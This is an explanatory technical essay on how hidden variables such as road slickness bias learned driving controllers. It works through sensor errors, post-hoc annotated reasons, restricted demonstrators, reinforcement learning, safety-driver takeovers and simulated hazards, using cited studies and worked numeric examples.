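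Risk estimates from the log are also far too low when the sensor is imperfect. In the log, drivers kept their speed only on dry roads, and every case ended safely. A 90% accurate sensor would have misread some of those roads as slick. The logged safe rate for keeping speed when the sensor reads "slick" is therefore 1.00, while the true rate is 0.19.

If drivers do sometimes keep speed on slick roads, accurate sensors on a few research cars could help cars that have none. The engineer would measure how often an action is safe on each surface, then average the two rates, weighted by how common each surface is. For keeping speed, this gives 0.55, the right rate for a controller that cannot perceive the surface.

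Some sensors may also detect a hazard late. A microphone can pick up a siren before the ambulance comes into view, but wheel slip reveals ice only once the tyres have begun to slide. If the car is driving gently, the tyres may not slide until the bend.

Even when the information arrives in time, the controller may not use it. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated encounters in which a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle comes out from behind an obstacle. They ran each encounter twice, once with normal visibility and once with obstacles the planner could see through. In 61 of the pedestrian tests, their search found a safe response only if the planner saw the pedestrian early.

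| Planner | Collisions, normal visibility | Collisions, transparent obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule-based planner (IDM) | 100% | 7.2% |
| PDM-Closed, which scores several proposed paths | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| LatentDriver, a learned planner | 73.9% | 73.9% |

LatentDriver did not improve with the extra information. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because it receives only the road users in an 80-by-20-metre box around the car, and a visible pedestrian can be outside that box.

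Extra information can prevent a collision that the planner could have avoided without it. In another set of tests, PDM-Closed had 56 collisions that did not occur when the obstacles were transparent. In 35 of them, a safe manoeuvre was still available after the hazard came into view.

### Reasons written after the drive

A written explanation could in principle describe any cue, including ones for which no sensor exists. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model that, like Alpamayo-1.5, writes a short reason for its next decision before it plans a path. Its training data include recorded drives with reasons attached. People and programs add these reasons after the drive, in the following way:

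1. The annotator watches the two seconds before a decision and lists the visible things that might have influenced it. For a sudden reaction, these two seconds usually end about half a second before the car changes its behaviour.
2. The annotator watches the next six seconds, discards the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe, and chooses the driver's decision from a fixed list, which includes yielding and changing lane.
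3. The annotator writes a reason that refers only to causes from the first step, along with the route or traffic rules where they apply.

Keeping the two parts of the clip separate prevents the annotator from attributing a decision to something that happened after it. If nothing on the list explains the decision, the annotator marks the cause as "UNOBSERVED". A different annotator checks each label, and experienced auditors review 10–20% of them. Large language models such as GPT-5 produce most of the labels by a similar procedure, and people verify about a tenth of the total.

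*Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that plans a path without giving reasons. In closed-loop simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These substantial gains don't show that the model's reasons match the drivers'. Learning to write plausible explanations might help the network attend to relevant objects even if an explanation is wrong about a particular driver.

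The annotator has only the recording to go on. Suppose a driver slows because of a horn while a cyclist is riding nearby. An annotator who can't hear the horn may write that the driver slowed for the cyclist. That label hides the fact that a cue is missing, and the controller learns to slow for cyclists in that position. GPT-5's judgements of the labels matched people's judgements 92% of the time, but their agreement can't reveal a cause that neither could observe.

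The guidelines also prioritize immediate causes, such as a stopped car ahead, over background conditions, which makes the explanations more specific. But if a driver brakes early for a stopped car because the road is slippery, the explanation may include only the car.

The "UNOBSERVED" mark could be the most useful label for studying hidden variables. The share of decisions with this mark would roughly indicate how often the cause is missing from the log. It would probably be an underestimate, because busy streets offer many other plausible causes. Asking drivers to say, as they drive, what they are responding to would produce better evidence, though people don't notice everything that influences them.

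Discarding unsafe clips makes sense for imitation, but it would make the log understate risk if someone later used it to estimate risk. In the earlier example where drivers keep speed in 10% of slick moments, the resulting crashes lower the logged safe rate for keeping speed to 0.85. Discarding those clips would return it to 1.00.

### Demonstrators who know no more than the learner

Engineers can also reduce what the demonstrator knows. In CARLA, the demonstrator is usually a program that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, while the learner has only cameras and other sensors. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, changed one of these programs so that it relied on what the learner could perceive:

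- It ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, taking weather and time of day into account.
- It responds only to traffic lights that the cameras can see.
- It no longer drives at the posted limit when nearby traffic is slower, because the learner doesn't receive the limit.
- It brakes for visible hazards nearby instead of relying on exact predictions of their movement, and it leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning.
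- It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain.

They then trained the same learner on the same amount of data from the original program and from the restricted one. They also changed how the learner receives its route. The original learner was given a single target point on the road ahead. When this point was in the next lane, the learner steered towards it and ignored hazards in the way. They fed the target point into an earlier part of the network so that the planner could weigh it against the traffic, and later supplied three points instead of one.

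The table gives the driving score on two sets of simulated routes, one with routes of about 2 kilometres and the other about 150 metres. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction.

| Training data and route input | Long routes (Longest6 v2) | Short routes (Bench2Drive) |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrator | 22.51 | 83.56 |
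| Restricted demonstrator | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Restricted demonstrator, target point used earlier | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Restricted demonstrator, three target points | 42.13 | 89.29 |

The restricted program drives no better than the original. Both score 73 on the long routes, and on the short ones the restricted program scores 96.8 and the original 97.0. The learner improved because the restricted program was easier to imitate. But the restricted program is also more cautious, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of hiding information from the benefit of wider safety margins.

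A demonstrator who cannot perceive W follows a behaviour policy π_b(A | X) that doesn't depend on W, so the log is not confounded. On the half-slick road, such drivers would do best to slow down every time. Their risk would be 5%, twice that of drivers who perceive the surface, but a clone's risk would fall from 15% to 5%. The log would contain no cases of keeping speed, so nobody could use it to estimate that action's risk.

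Nguyen and colleagues say it remains open whether these principles apply to human demonstrations. A person in a car can't ignore a horn just because they are asked to. But a remote driver who sees only the car's camera images, without sound or the feel of the road, would have roughly the same information as a camera-based controller. That driver might also drive worse, and would need a safe place to practise.

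### What the controller's own actions reveal

A controller that doesn't perceive W cannot choose its actions according to W. In data from its own driving, P(W | X, A) therefore equals P(W | X), and

P(X' | X, A) = P(X' | X, do(A))

Simple counting then gives the deployment statistics, without a mediator, an instrument or a sensitivity factor. If the controller also uses data from earlier in the trip, that data may contain evidence about W, so X has to include everything the controller uses.

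The drawback is that the controller has to take the dangerous action. On the half-slick road, keeping speed always looks safe in the log. If the controller kept speed five times, the probability of five safe results would be 0.55^5, or about 5%. It would therefore have about a 95% chance of showing that keeping speed is not always safe, but only by failing on the road.

Learning about rare dangers requires far more driving. To show with 95% confidence that an action fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, the controller would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, that many attempts would cause about three failures on average.

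Engineers can reduce the danger by testing at low speed or on a closed track, but they must then justify applying the results to higher speeds or other roads.

### Expert correction, reinforcement learning and self-play

DAgger, the expert-correction method described earlier, supplies examples of situations that good drivers rarely get into. Gerstenecker and colleagues found a need for such examples when they moved their simulated car closer and closer to a construction site. The planner didn't steer more sharply to compensate, and its planned path ran into the obstacle, because its teacher had nearly always changed lane in the same way and it had memorised that path.

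Expert correction doesn't remove the hidden variable, because the expert's answers still depend on W. If an expert who perceives the surface were asked what to do at 1,000 moments on the half-slick road, they would answer "keep speed" 250 times. A controller with no evidence about the surface would learn to keep speed a quarter of the time, with the same 15% risk as an ordinary clone. The results of its own driving would reveal this risk, but DAgger trains on the expert's answers instead.

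In reinforcement learning, the controller learns from the results of its own actions. It tries different actions, receives a reward for each result and gradually chooses the actions with higher rewards more often. It usually trains in a simulator because its early attempts cause many crashes.

In simulation, planners trained by reinforcement learning do about as well as imitation planners in some tests and worse in others. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that the reinforcement-learning planner Think2Drive succeeded in 85.4% of Bench2Drive's short scenarios, compared with 83.8% for their own imitation planner. On Longest6 v2, the reinforcement-learning planner CaRL had a driving score of 64, compared with 74.7 for the imitation planner. All three planners received exact information about their surroundings from the simulator, so these results don't show how well either approach handles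 a hidden condition.

In self-play, copies of the controller drive among each other in a simulator and learn from the results. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained drivers this way in *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025). Training without human logs avoids confounding by what human drivers perceived, but it also removes the main source of information about how people drive. The copies may therefore develop habits that differ from those of human drivers. For example, nothing in self-play would teach them Pittsburgh's custom for left turns unless someone programmed it into the simulator.

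### The simulator needs the right number of icy roads

Reinforcement learning and self-play both produce deployment statistics for the simulator, which may differ from those for the road. The simulator has to include the hidden condition, keep it from the controller and make it as common as it is in reality. The half-slick road shows why the frequency matters. In this example, the safe rates on each surface stay the same and only the simulated share of slick roads changes.

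| Slick roads in the simulator | Keeping speed, safe rate | Slowing down, safe rate | What the controller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | Keep speed |
| 5% | 0.955 | 0.905 | Keep speed |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.91 | Either |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.95 | Slow down |

A controller trained with 5% slick roads would keep its speed and fail 45% of the time on the real road. But a simulator with more danger than the real world doesn't necessarily produce a safer controller. If only 5% of real roads were slick but half of the simulated ones were, the controller would always slow down and would fail 9.5% of the time on real roads, compared with 4.5% if it kept its speed.

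The true frequency is hard to obtain because the log doesn't record the condition, which is also why the simulator is necessary. Weather records, road sensors or a sample of cars with friction sensors could provide an estimate. The frequency must also be right for each recorded state, since ice is more common on bridges and in shade than on the average road.

### A large log and a few trials

A company may have millions of recorded moments but very few in which its controller acted by itself. Adding them together would waste the controller's data. Suppose the company has the half-slick log of 1,000 moments, and the controller then slows down 100 times, staying safe in 95, and keeps speed 10 times, staying safe in 6.

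| Action | Log alone | Controller's trials alone | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 250 of 250 (1.00) | 6 of 10 (0.60) | 256 of 260 (0.985) |
| Slow down | 725 of 750 (0.967) | 95 of 100 (0.95) | 820 of 850 (0.965) |

The trials show the correct ranking, but keeping speed still looks better in the combined data because the biased log is so much larger. If the log had a million moments, the four failures would be undetectable in the combined data.

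The engineer can still use the log to set limits on the safe rate for each action. Without any assumptions, the log puts the safe rate for slowing down between 0.725 and 0.975. The 100 trials alone give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.89 to 0.98, and combining the two narrows the range to about 0.89 to 0.975. For keeping speed, the log gives a range of 0.25 to 1.00, which the ten trials narrow to between 0.26 and 0.88. Slowing down therefore appears to be safer, but the trials needed to find this out included nine failures.

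Wang, Yang and Wang, who gave the example of braking on ice, use the log more fully. Their method first corrects the log for confounding, which requires either a record of enough of the hidden variables or a mediator like those described earlier. The controller then explores mainly where the corrected log is uninformative. They prove that, if the correction is valid, this can reduce the reward lost during learning below what is possible without a log, and that the loss shrinks towards zero as the corrected log becomes more informative.

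The method also explores optimistically, so it favours uncertain actions that might turn out well. Learning this way is efficient in a simulator, but on a real icy road it would encourage the controller to try maintaining its speed.

### Safety-driver takeovers

Companies usually test a controller on public roads with a safety driver, who takes over when the situation looks dangerous. This protects people, but it brings the hidden variable back into the data. The controller doesn't perceive the ice, but the safety driver may, and the safety driver decides which of the controller's actions to interrupt.

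Suppose the controller maintains its speed in 1,000 moments on the half-slick road. The safety driver takes over in 80% of the slick moments and in 10% of the dry ones.

| Surface | Takeovers | Controller continued | Of these, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| Slick | 400 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 460 |

Among the moments without a takeover, keeping speed was safe in 460 of 550, a rate of 0.84, while the true rate is 0.55. More perceptive safety drivers prevent more crashes but make the remaining data more misleading. If the safety driver noticed every slick road, the rate would be 1.00, as in the original log.

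Counting every takeover as a crash that the safety driver prevented gives 460 safe moments out of 1,000, or 0.46. This is too low, because some takeovers happened on dry roads and a few of those on slick roads would have ended safely without the takeover. If all the takeovers were unnecessary, the rate would be 0.91. The data are therefore consistent with any rate between 0.46 and 0.91 unless the company finds out what would have happened without each takeover. It could continue the drive in simulation, but the simulation would need the road's friction at that moment, which the log omits.

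Takeovers also make confounded training examples, because a controller that learns to copy the safety driver's braking may not have the cue that prompted it. Engineers can still use takeovers to find where the controller's information is inadequate, especially if the safety driver records the reason immediately. If the driver reports hearing a siren, for example, engineers know to add a microphone.

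### Adding simulated hazards to real logs

Adding simulated emergencies to a real driving log can provide experience the log lacks, without putting anyone in danger. Ma and colleagues insert a hazard into scenes from the Waymo Open Motion dataset, timing it to come out from behind an obstacle at a chosen moment. A program that is given everyone's future movements then searches up to 1,316 manoeuvres for a safe response. The safe responses become demonstrations for the planner.

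They trained one version of LatentDriver further on logs alone and another on equal parts logs and demonstrations. They then tested both on new encounters, including 484 in which the search had found a safe response after the hazard became visible.

| Result | Logs only | Logs and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Collided with the hazard | 78.4% | 23.7% |
| Completed the encounter safely | 6.5% | 37.8% |
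| Arrived late, or never got close enough to set off the hazard | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| Average distance in 8 seconds with the hazard removed | 71.1 m | 58.4 m |

The distances are averages over all 644 of the study's generated tests. They could mean that the planner had simply learned to drive slowly. To check, the researchers slowed the logs-only version until it covered the same distance. Slowing it produced 57% of the reduction in collisions but few safe responses, so slower driving explains much of the gain but not all of it.

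The planner also became more hesitant in ordinary traffic. In 148 recorded encounters with no inserted hazard, the number in which it stopped rose from 4.0 to 28.7, averaged over three training runs. Ma and colleagues don't classify these stops as needless, and some may have been sensible. But the training showed no safety benefit in these encounters, and the share in which the planner's car and the other road user touched rose from 3.4% to 23.4%.

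Most of the extra contacts were vehicles hitting the planner's car from behind, because replayed vehicles can't brake when the car in front stops. Contacts that were the planner's fault rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%. When the researchers allowed following vehicles to brake after noticing the planner's car one second late, the total was 6.1%. Some of the planner's stops were so abrupt that the vehicle behind had to brake hard, which would also be a hazard on a real road.

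The planner may hesitate because hazards were unrealistically frequent in its training data. Half of the training examples came from encounters with an inserted hazard, whereas Ma and colleagues found only three natural conflicts that met their criteria when they replayed 33,648 recorded scenes with a standard simulated driver. But reducing the share of these examples to a quarter made little difference in the generated tests. The planner still arrived late or never set off the hazard in 28.6% of them, and its collision rate was 24.3%.

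The information in the demonstrations seems to have mattered more. Some demonstrations used transparent obstacles, so the demonstrator began responding before the hazard would normally have been visible. With only normal-visibility demonstrations, the planner travelled 65.1 metres instead of 58.4 and stopped in 21.0 of the ordinary encounters instead of 28.7. It safely completed more of the generated tests (41.9%), but its collision rate rose slightly to 26.9%. This is consistent with the CARLA results on restricted demonstrators. However, the two sets of demonstrations also contained different encounters, so visibility may not be the only reason for the difference.

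The amount of training on artificial emergencies can matter too. Theocharous and colleagues trained the planner SparseDrive for five passes over 100 ordinary scenes and 100 artificial emergencies. Its closed-loop performance peaked after the second pass, so they used the version from that pass. An engineer who watched only the training error might have kept training past that pass.
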